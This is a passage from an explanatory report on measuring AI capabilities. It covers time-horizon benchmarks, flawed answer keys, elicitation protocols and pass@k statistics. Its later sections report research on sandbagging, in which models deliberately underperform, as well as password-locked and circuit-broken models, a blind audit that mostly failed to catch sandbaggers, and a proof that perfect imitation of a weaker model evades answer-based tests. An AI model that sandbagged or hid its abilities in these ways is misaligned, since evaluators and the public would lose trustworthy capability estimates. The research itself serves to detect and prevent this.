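The top of the interval is three to four times the bottom for the first four models, but more than twelve times for Opus 4.6, because few tasks were left that the model couldn't do. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in the set. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

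The invented example shows how this widens the error. Its longest tasks take four hours. If a better model solved 80% of those, its horizon would be longer than any of the tasks, and METR would have to infer it from the steepness of the curve. The horizon would be 16 hours if b = 1 but eight if b = 2. Small decisions in the analysis can then change the result. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a term that discourages extreme curves. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The first four rows of the table date from before that change.

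In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR had only about five tasks that long and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper limit on its time horizon. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, though it still sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR judged the new model to be roughly on trend, but relied partly on information from Anthropic. A benchmark that can't set an upper limit can still show that a model is at least as good as the last one, which is about as much as success on one very ambitious task shows.

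METR's answer was to write longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents the results. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did much worse. Growth on the main measure remained exponential. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

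At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, whereas doubling every seven months multiplies it by just over three. The January task set had already shown a similarly fast pace. Its doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, compared with about 110 days (3.6 months) now. With the longer tasks, METR confirmed that the recent pace has continued, which it couldn't have done with the old ones.

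The trend in time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, or a little over four months of progress at the current pace. ErnestScribbler notes that the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, which can't be checked from the public data.

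The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR switched to its January task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were largely the same. Its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR believes the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Keeping the tasks fixed would have avoided the shift, but the old set was running out of tasks hard enough to measure newer models.

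### Scores that are too high or too low

Critics of benchmarks have long made two opposing complaints. The first is that scores overstate ability. One cause, which worries Kapoor and colleagues, is that models practise on similar tasks. Epoch AI calls an extreme form of this "benchmaxxing", in which developers pursue high scores while the model lags at the skills the test was meant to measure. Answers can also leak into the training text. A model that would score 60% without leaked answers will score 70% if it has memorised the answers to a quarter of the questions.

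Leaked tests distort a trend more than one would guess from a single ranking, because newer models have had more chances to see an old test. Testers can guard against this by keeping their tasks secret. METR, for instance, runs its private tasks on an open model only if the company hosting the model agrees to store no data. Secrecy doesn't solve the whole problem, because developers can still produce similar tasks.

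Some evidence suggests that practice on similar tasks can't explain all of the improvement. Models have also improved on an Epoch AI benchmark of puzzles from a game it won't name, which developers are unlikely to have used for training. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models write large software packages, they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. It is unclear how far this holds for work that is hard to check.

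A score can also be too high because the test checks too little. SWE-bench accepts a change to a program if it passes a set of automated tests, but the program's maintainers also need code they can read and extend for years. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that in METR research published in March 2026, maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. Maintainers also reject many changes by human programmers, so the finding doesn't show that half of the benchmark's successes were worthless. Still, a team can't conclude from a score of 80% on SWE-bench that it could hand over 80% of its problems.

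The second complaint is that scores understate ability because the test is broken. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR dropped 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40. Most of these had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy opportunities for reward hacking. Together they made up about a third of the set, which skilled people had built carefully and METR had already used for the best-known chart in the field. Some faults would have lowered scores and others would have raised them.

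Errors in an answer key distort the scores of the best models most. If 10 of 200 answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model will score 95%, and a slightly worse model may appear to be its equal. A model that scores 98% must have given at least six of the wrong answers, which suggests that the answers leaked or that the model shares a mistake with the people who wrote the key. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent errors may be errors in the test. Suppose testers give a model 50 unpublished physics calculations and mark five of its answers wrong, but four of those five are mistakes in the human solutions. The model's true score is then 49 out of 50 instead of 45. Testers who relied on the original key would underestimate the model, and they would have no reason to suspect the key unless they read the model's work.

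Safety filters can also lower scores. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) found that filters reduced the overall results of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on its benchmark, so it also includes a ranking without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the fields where filters sometimes intervene. The right ranking depends on the user. Someone buying a tool for security work needs the score with filters on, but a government worried about stolen or unfiltered models needs to know what the model could do without filters.

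These faults are easier to find in a benchmark than in a one-off project. Anyone with access to the tasks can recheck the answer key, and METR could withdraw its bad tasks and recalculate the time horizons of 14 models. If someone misjudges a single demonstration, there may be nothing to compare it with.

### Harder tests

Benchmark developers mostly respond to saturation by building harder benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI described the old recipe for a reasoning benchmark: text-only tasks, a short time horizon, answers that are easy to grade, and experts who can do better than the models. It considers this recipe obsolete and proposes dropping at least one of the four features.

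A benchmark that goes beyond text can still be easy to make. On a staff outing, Epoch AI's researchers laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the manual each part first appears in. The best models got about 40% right, while people seemed to need well under half an hour to do the task.

Some benchmarks have longer tasks. In MirrorCode, models write software packages that could take a person weeks, though the setting is highly structured and the requirements are exact. Epoch AI thinks models are especially well suited to such projects because they can keep comparing their work with the specification and improving it. It therefore expects only the harder projects to remain difficult, such as writing a C compiler as good and as fast as the ones people commonly use. MirrorCode is close to the ambitious projects described in the previous section,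 but its tasks and scoring are fixed.

When answers are hard to grade, testers can use existing systems in which people judge each other's work. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants. Epoch AI suggests doing the same with research-paper prizes, law reviews and short-story contests. This approach loses some of the advantages of a fixed benchmark because the judges and competitors change from year to year.

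The last option is to set tasks that experts can't do, or tasks with no best possible answer. FrontierMath: Open Problems does the first, with unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. PostTrainBench does the second by measuring how well an AI system can carry out the later stages of another model's training. The top score was 51.1% in May, and testers can keep scoring models after they pass the human level.

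Harder tests don't always last long. In the same article, Epoch AI mentioned ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that models must work out for themselves, as a plausible example of a format that still had room for higher scores. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability.

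When the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx in November 2026, the best model scored just 12%, which left plenty of room for improvement. The benchmark covers eleven fields, including chip design, finance, law, biology and software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expect advanced AI to earn the most money, and left out others such as government and insurance. They consider OpenAI's GDPval outdated because it dates from September 2025, when few people used agents, and because its designers didn't write the tasks for agents.

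Fourteen specialist companies helped make GDPx. Kan and colleagues explain that if the best models are to solve a finance or cybersecurity task less than a fifth of the time, it takes real expertise to make sure the task is hard for the right reasons. A task can also be hard because it is unfair. But selecting tasks for difficulty changes what the score means. A score of 12% on tasks chosen to defeat current models doesn't mean that the models can do only 12% of valuable work. In finance and law, nearly every model scored exactly zero, so for now GDPx can't be used to distinguish good models from bad ones in those fields, a fault that Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

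ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels) is meant to extract more information from each task, hard or easy. A team led by the University of Cambridge published the method in Nature in April 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the researchers first rate each task on 18 dimensions, such as how much attention or reasoning it demands and how unusual it is. They then run a model on many rated tasks to find the level of each demand at which it begins to fail. Those levels make up the model's ability profile. To predict the model's result on a new task, they rate it on the same dimensions and compare its demands with the profile.

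An average score isn't enough to predict how well a model will do a particular job. Two models may both score 70%, one because it fails when a task needs specialist knowledge and the other because it loses track of long instructions. A hospital that wants to summarise long patient records would do better with the first if the records need little specialist knowledge, but it couldn't tell that from the average scores.

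The researchers also used the ratings to examine the benchmarks, and found that many test abilities other than the ones they are meant to test. They think the same problem explains much of the argument over whether models can reason. Some reasoning tests need only basic problem-solving, while others need advanced logic and deep knowledge, so one model can pass the first kind and fail the second. In the Tower of Hanoi results, models solved the puzzle with a few disks but failed with more, which shows the same pattern within a single puzzle.

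According to the Cambridge team, the profiles accurately predict success and failure on tasks a model has never seen. If that holds up for long projects, a tester could use a profile to choose an ambitious task near a model's limit instead of guessing. But the profile has to come from tasks the model sometimes fails. If the model passes every task that demands reasoning, its limit on that dimension is above the hardest task in the set, and the researchers face the same shortage of hard tasks that METR had with Mythos 5.

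## The case for systematic elicitation

METR couldn't set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's time horizon, and an upper limit is what safety evaluators most want. Suppose a developer has to decide whether its new model could guide an amateur through breaking into a hospital's computer network. If it couldn't, the developer can release it with ordinary precautions. But someone first has to show that the model would fail however people use it, which requires an upper limit on its ability.

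An ambitious project can't supply that bound, because a success shows only that the model can do at least this much, and a failure may only show that the tester set the model up badly. A benchmark run with default settings shows what the model does when nobody tries very hard. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes the AI Security Institute's work, points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let an agent solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would help.

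Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cites research in which small changes to a prompt's format changed open models' scores by up to 76 percentage points. Safety evaluators therefore want systematic elicitation before anyone concludes that a model can't do a task.

### The AI Security Institute's protocol

In July 2025, the AI Security Institute described how its researchers run elicitation experiments in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The paper cites research in which elicitation improved a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. The protocol is a checklist that lets the institute's teams compare and repeat each other's experiments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on it in *Best Practice* (2026), which advises outside evaluators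 on how to divide up their tasks.

Suppose researchers have 200 short tasks in network security and want to know how many a new model can solve. They first run the model with a plain prompt and a simple scaffold, as a baseline for measuring how much their later work adds. They also decide in advance how to analyse the results, and try the whole procedure on a small scale to find faults.

They then split the tasks into three sets with no overlap. The exploratory set has two to five tasks, and the researchers read the model's answers to these by hand to see how it behaves. They try out prompts, settings and tools on the tuning set, which has 70% to 80% of the tasks. The evaluation set has the remaining 20% to 30%. Nobody looks at it during tuning, and only its score goes into the final report. With 200 tasks, the sets might have 3, 150 and 47. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb,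 because the number of tasks in each set is what matters.

The tasks are split because trying many prompts and keeping the best one selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose researchers try 20 prompts that would each solve half of all such tasks in the long run. If luck affects each prompt independently, the best of the 20 will solve about 58% of the 150 tuning tasks, although it is no better than the others. On new tasks, it will drop back to about 50%. The Network calls reusing the tuning tasks for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

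Tuning starts with the worst failures, such as an agent that doesn't know how to call its tools. The researchers then try the prompting techniques they know, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, and may have several copies of the model criticise each other's answers. They write down what they changed, why, and what effect it had. The institute wants them to report the changes that didn't help, too, so that colleagues don't repeat them. Finally, they run the best setup on the 47 evaluation tasks. If the model solves about half, the standard error is 7 percentage points. It is this large because the researchers used most of the tasks for tuning.

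Some failures have nothing to do with ability, and evaluators need a rule for handling them. METR's (2024) example guidelines sort failures into three kinds. Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly any task, as when an agent submits its answer unchecked with most of its token budget left. Evaluators may fix these even in the final test, or count the run as a success. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to reduce these on the tuning tasks, but must leave them uncorrected in the final test. Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on one task and hurts on another. For example, an agent may run out of tokens because it checks every step too carefully, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators can either fix tradeoffs in the final test or work on them only during tuning.

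Without such a rule, testers could excuse as many or as few failures as they liked. But METR hadn't checked whether failures fall into these groups, and called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Two kinds of upper bound

The institute also uses elicitation to estimate what attackers with different levels of skill, expert knowledge and computing power could do. This gives one kind of upper bound, on what a human user could get out of the model. The argument is that if testers at least as capable as the attackers have tried as hard as the attackers would and failed, the attackers would fail too. Testers can often defend the comparison of skill, since a dozen specialists working full time for a month will probably get more out of a model than one amateur criminal.

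The weak point is that the comparison has to stay true for the months or years a model is in use, while outsiders keep finding better prompts and scaffolds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives new elicitation methods as a reason to test a model again. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can retest it and restrict access if the results get worse. A developer that publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't take them back. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore asks for elicitation before release whenever the developer will have no control afterwards. In either case, the paper treats the developer's result as a lower bound, because someone with a better scaffold or more computing power may exceed it.

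The other kind of bound is on what the model itself might do in deployment but not in the test. A bank might want a model to write its security software but worry that the model could hide flaws in the code. No attacker is involved, so it doesn't matter how the testers' skill compares with an attacker's. The testers have to show either that the model wasn't holding back during the test, or that their methods would have brought out the ability even if it was.

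Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) explains that a test without fine-tuning is trustworthy only if the model isn't gaming it. This is easy to accept for a weak model, because it can't plan to do badly on purpose and its scores are about what one would expect from similar, smaller models. As models become more capable, testers have to rely more on fine-tuning. They must then assume that a model that would hold back in the test also holds back on the training tasks, that the training penalises it for doing so, and that the penalty removes the habit in the test as well.

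The second premise is the weakest once a model is better than the people testing it, because they can penalise a poor attempt only if they recognise it as poor. If the model can find flaws that no human tester would find, it could match the testers' best work and still be hiding most of its ability.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulation needs evaluators to state such assumptions openly. One of its examples is the common practice of testing for simpler abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. This works only if the gap between them, in time and in computing power, is long enough for someone to notice the simpler abilities and stop development before the dangerous one appears.

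### Refusals and sandbagging

Refusals and safety filters can also hide a model's ability, and they lowered two models' results on GDPx. METR counts refusals as spurious failures. Some refusals are hard to recognise, as when a model does half the task and suggests that someone else finish it.

The Network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on during the test and to explain that choice. Developers can give trusted testers access to a model without safeguards. Testers without that access should say so, since readers may otherwise mistake the effect of a filter for a lack of ability.

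Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, is harder to detect because a deliberate mistake can look like an ordinary one. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging that a developer causes from sandbagging that arises in the model itself. For the second kind, it cites controlled experiments by Meinke and colleagues (2024) in which models underperformed without being told to. Developers might have their own reasons to cause sandbagging, and *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) draws a comparison to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' emissions from inspectors.

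### Models with a password

Checking whether an elicitation method finds hidden abilities requires knowing which abilities are there. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker one when it didn't. They could measure a model's true ability by including the password. They then tried to recover that ability without the password by fine-tuning the model.

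One good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject often unlocked performance in others, even when the experimenters had used a different password for each.

Poor demonstrations worked much less well. When the experimenters used answers from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed the weaker one but often stayed far below its true ability, however many examples it saw. As Greenblatt and colleagues note, this weakens the conclusions one can draw from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise with any model that is better than the people or models available to teach it.

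The experimenters also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the correct ones. This recovered most of the ability in programming but much less in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely gave a correct answer to reinforce. A model that never gave good answers in training could keep its ability hidden from this method.

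Hofstätter and colleagues built a more resistant kind of locked model for *The Elicitation Game* (2025) using circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. In November 2026, Niyigaba and colleagues compared several methods on these circuit-broken models and on ordinary password-locked ones. Each type came in two versions, one built on a basic Mistral model and one on a Mistral model trained to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

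| Method | Password-locked, basic | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, basic | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling (starting the answer for the model) | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
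| Niyigaba and colleagues' own method | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

No method worked best on all four models. On the password-locked pair, both ways of changing the prompt beat ordinary fine-tuning, which seems to contradict the results from 2024. The newer experiments may have used too few demonstrations, since they compare sets as small as four and sixteen. Worked examples did well on the password-locked models but badly on the circuit-broken ones. An evaluator who doesn't know whether or how an ability is hidden in a model would have to try all of these methods.

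Niyigaba and colleagues' own method compares the activity of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, when the model answers honestly and when it sandbags. Within groups of heads that normally work together, activity became less closely linked during sandbagging. When they switched off the heads that changed most, the model recovered some of the suppressed ability, and its accuracy when answering honestly fell by at most 1.25 percentage points. The method in the table goes further by training small adjustments to those heads.

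The experiment also included models that sandbagged only because a prompt told them to. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU from 27% to 73%, but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Fine-tuning all of Mistral-24B's weights raised its accuracy to 68%. If a tester had tried only worked examples, Mistral-24B would have seemed to lack knowledge it had.

### A blind test

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested what happens when the evaluators don't know. Researchers from the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the safety organisation FAR.AI split into two teams. One team prepared five models, of which two sandbagged and three were harmless, and gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the other team.

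The second team spent up to 160 person-hours looking for the sandbaggers without training the models, and classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. One of these was a copy of a small public model with inert layers added to make it look bigger, and the team found its mistakes suspicious because it expected better from a model that size. An AI agent that analysed the transcripts counted another harmless model's accuracy of 49.9% as evidence against it because the figure was so close to 50%.

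In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from a stronger model fully restored one sandbagger's performance, and the team confidently identified it. The other sandbagger held back only on hacking exercises that required tools, and the team ran out of time to set up training for those. In the end, the team still judged only two of the five models correctly, partly because training had also raised a harmless model's GPQA score by ten percentage points, so the team continued to accuse it of sandbagging.

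A later check showed that training on one demonstration would have raised the second sandbagger's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Training therefore seems to have taught the model something as well as removing the lock. Evaluators should count what a model can quickly learn if attackers will be able to train it. But to find out whether the model is concealing something, evaluators have to separate new learning from the removal of the lock, which the second team couldn't do reliably.

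Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on tasks like those in the test, which removes sandbagging whether or not anyone has detected it. They can't say how often this would work, because they studied only ten models, five of them from a practice round.

### Planted and natural locks

A lock that researchers plant in a model may be easier to open than one that arises naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their models learned a simple rule about a password, whereas a natural model's behaviour could depend on the situation in much more complicated ways. Their locked models had also just received extra training in the hidden skill, which probably made it easier to elicit. In a small-scale experiment, models that had the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later. Taylor and colleagues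 add that a model that reasons in writing about how to sandbag might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapts to the test.

There is little evidence from models that nobody has tampered with. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) provides some, though for behaviours rather than abilities. The researchers train a model on blatant examples of a behaviour but let training change only a small, random share of the adjustable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should learn it more readily.

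One of the models they studied was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run it. Their test prompts had not revealed this behaviour. When they trained only 5% of the parameters, the model showed it 64% as strongly as when they trained all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in this model. Training all the parameters removed this difference, because the model then learned all three behaviours.

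This suggests a way to tell whether training taught a model a behavior or revealed one it already had, which the second team struggled to do in the blind test. But training can make any of these models produce an angry reply, and the results could differ for a hidden skill in chemistry or hacking. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

### What a negative result is worth

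In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves that some sandbagging is impossible to detect from answers alone. If a model answers exactly as a weaker model would, a tester who sees only the answers can't tell the two apart. More prompting doesn't help, because the model can keep answering the same way. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model has an ability, but they can show that it lacks one only if we assume it is cooperating. The blind test came close to this situation, since sandbaggers that learned to copy a real weaker model were harder to detect than those instructed to do badly.

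The proof requires perfect imitation, which a real model may not manage. It also covers only tests of the model's replies, and testers can sometimes change the weights. So a negative result is still evidence, and its strength depends on how good the procedure is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends measuring the procedure's quality with a positive control, a model that definitely has the ability, to see how often the procedure finds it. A high detection rate isn't enough, because if the procedure flags models that lack the ability just as often, its results carry no information.

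Suppose evaluators think there is a probability π that a new model has a dangerous ability. Their procedure finds the ability in a fraction d of the models that have it and never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability after all is

π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

With π = 30%, the probability falls to about 4% if d = 90%, but only to 18% if d = 50%. To estimate d, the evaluators might try the procedure on ten locked models. Even if it succeeded on all ten, d could plausibly be as low as 74%, which would leave a probability of 10%. If the new model notices that it is being tested and the locked ones didn't, d could be much lower.

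### What regulators and companies require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets safety commitments for its signatories. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code's Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimizes both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The elicitation must also match what potential misusers could do and how people are likely to use the model. The code thus requires evidence on both kinds of upper bound. Its examples of suitable measures include fine-tuning the model and changing the computing effort, scaffold, tools and prompts. The Network notes that Appendix 3 also requires results to be reproducible and to hold outside the test.

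Under their own safety frameworks, as Taylor and colleagues describe them, the companies use dangerous-capability tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to use fine-tuning in such tests, according to Greenblatt and colleagues. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the published practices of eight developers with the code. It recorded that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had used flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and reported pass@5 in some tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 suits an upper bound because an attacker can also try five times.

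The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of such models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. But Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions.

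### Cost and when to stop

Thorough elicitation is expensive. Trying 20 prompts on 150 tasks, with five attempts at each, takes 15,000 runs, which cost $7,500 at 50 cents a run. If each run cost about $1,000, as Kapoor and colleagues spent on their iPhone app, the total would be $15 million. Evaluators can afford thorough elicitation for short tasks, but only a few variations for projects that take days. The Network admits it doesn't know which steps evaluators with little money should prioritize, or whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough. Time is also limited, and the second team in the blind test ran out before it could finish its training setup.

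The more basic objection is that nobody knows when to stop trying new methods. A score that stops rising, or a capability curve that levels off, may reflect the limit of the model or only the limit of the methods tried so far. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning could leave a model's mathematics score almost flat while a single demonstration recovered most of the missing performance.

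Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should keep working on elicitation until they have fixed every spurious failure they find on the tuning tasks. They should also have either dealt with all the major kinds of failure or worked on the five most important and found that new kinds keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin covers what better elicitation might add. Ideally, another team later tries to beat their result.

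This rule can't guarantee an upper bound, but it makes the decision to stop a prediction that later results can prove wrong. If other teams often get much more out of a model soon after its evaluators stop, the evaluators are stopping too early or their safety margins are too small. Outsiders can't check this without knowing what the evaluators tried, so *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* asks developers to publish each result as a lower bound, along with the conditions under which they obtained it.

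## Whether a failed attempt shows that a model cannot do the task

Evaluators publish a result as a lower bound because a success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. Users of OpenAI's GPT-3 were already arguing in 2020 that sampling from a model, which means having it write answers, can prove that it knows something but not that it doesn't. If a model writes nonsense when asked for a mathematical proof, the cause may be the prompt, the settings or chance. Nobody can try every prompt, so failed attempts can't rule out that another prompt would work.

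Successes have a weakness too, on tests with few possible answers, where a single correct answer may be a lucky guess.

Trying again after a failure doesn't always help. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At temperature zero, GPT-3 gave the same answer to a given prompt every time. A commenter in the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that some widely shared failures came from this setting. The commenter said the prompt happened to lead to a wrong answer, so every repeat was wrong, but generating several varied answers and ranking them might have found the right one almost every time.

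The best-known early case is from 2022, though it is dated because current models reason before answering without being asked. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues) tested a version of GPT-3 on school arithmetic problems that take several steps. The model solved 17.7% of them with a plain prompt and 78.7% when the prompt included the words "Let's think step by step". The researchers always took the model's most likely next token, so rerunning the plain prompt would have produced the same failures.

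Eight worked examples in the prompt raised the score above 78.7%, to 93%. According to *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, and a longer phrase found by a computer search gave 82%. Someone who stopped at any of these scores could have taken it for the best the model could do. On one set of common-sense questions, though, the added words lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

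In the same experiments, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it. It scored 12.8% with one phrase prompting for the final answer and 53.8% with another. Guessing would give about 50%, so the lower score should have looked suspicious on its own. It probably reflects answers in the wrong form more than confusion about coins.

### What a run of failures rules out

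Suppose a model in a given setup completes a task with probability p, and each attempt is independent of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time will almost certainly fail if tested once, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

The same formula gives the highest success rate consistent with a run of failures. After n failures, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the value of p at which n failures in a row have a 5% chance of happening.

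| Failures in a row | Success rates still compatible at the 95% level |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 95% |
| 5 | Up to 45% |
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 59 | Up to 5% |
| 299 | Up to 1% |

For a longer series of failures, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of failures. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 failures, which is affordable for short tasks but would cost $59,000 for something like the iPhone app test, at about $1,000 per attempt.

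A failure is much stronger evidence against a claim that a model does a task reliably than against a claim that it can do the task at all. If a company says its agent handles 99% of refunds correctly, two failures in two tries should happen only once in 10,000 such tests, so a few failures may be enough to reject the company's claim.

Testers who have several runs can also estimate pass@k directly. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that putting the observed success rate into the simple formula gives an answer that is too low on average. The paper instead calculates how often k runs, picked at random from those already made, would include a success. With one success in ten runs, this method gives a pass@5 of 50%, while the simple formula gives 41%.

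### Attempts that fail together

On real benchmarks, repeated attempts help much less than they would if every task had the same chance of success. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, in which each request builds on the code the agent wrote for the previous ones. They ran every chain eight times per agent. On average, an agent completed 51% of the chains in a single attempt, and at least one of the eight attempts succeeded on 71% of them. If every chain had the same 51% chance each time, that second figure would be more than 99%.

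The chains differ in difficulty, and the hard ones tend to be hard for every agent. On the first attempt, all ten agents completed 16% of the chains and none completed another 16%. Cuadron and Gupta calculate that fewer than one chain would fall in either group if the agents failed independently. In an extreme case, a model would always complete half the tasks and never the other half, so its score would be 50% however many attempts it made. More generally, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula overstates pass@k whenever success rates differ between tasks.

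Extra attempts can keep raising the share of problems solved for a very long time. On any problem that a model sometimes solves, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by a constant factor with each extra attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average over many problems falls far more slowly, as a power law, because a few problems have tiny success rates. In logs that Bay and Yearick reanalysed, Llama-3-8B, a small and now old model, solved 27% of competition mathematics problems per attempt. With 10,000 attempts at each problem, it solved 98% at least once, though some of those successes may have been lucky guesses.

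A correct answer among many attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise it. Bay and Yearick also tested an even smaller model, with 256 attempts per problem. The right answer appeared for 88% of the problems but was the most common answer for only 45%. More attempts won't fix this, because they only make the lead of the most common wrong answer clearer. Programmers with a test suite can pick out the right answer whenever it appears, but someone who has to rely on the most common answer will be right on only 45% of the problems.

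Repeated attempts at a single problem may be independent if each starts fresh with the same settings. Bay and Yearick found that the small model's success rate varied between sessions almost no more than chance would produce. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that requests to a service may share caches or the same snapshot of search results, which can make attempts less independent. Even independent attempts have the same prompt, tools and limits, so fifty failures put an upper bound only on the success rate of that setup, and another setup may do much better.

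The engineer in the invented flood-forecasting example ran into both problems. Without access to the old program, her model failed three times. Three failures are consistent with any success rate up to 63%, which is close to the two in three she saw with access, so she could hardly tell the setups apart from the counts alone. Her logs were better evidence because they showed that the model couldn't reproduce the snowmelt calculation.

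### The token-budget study

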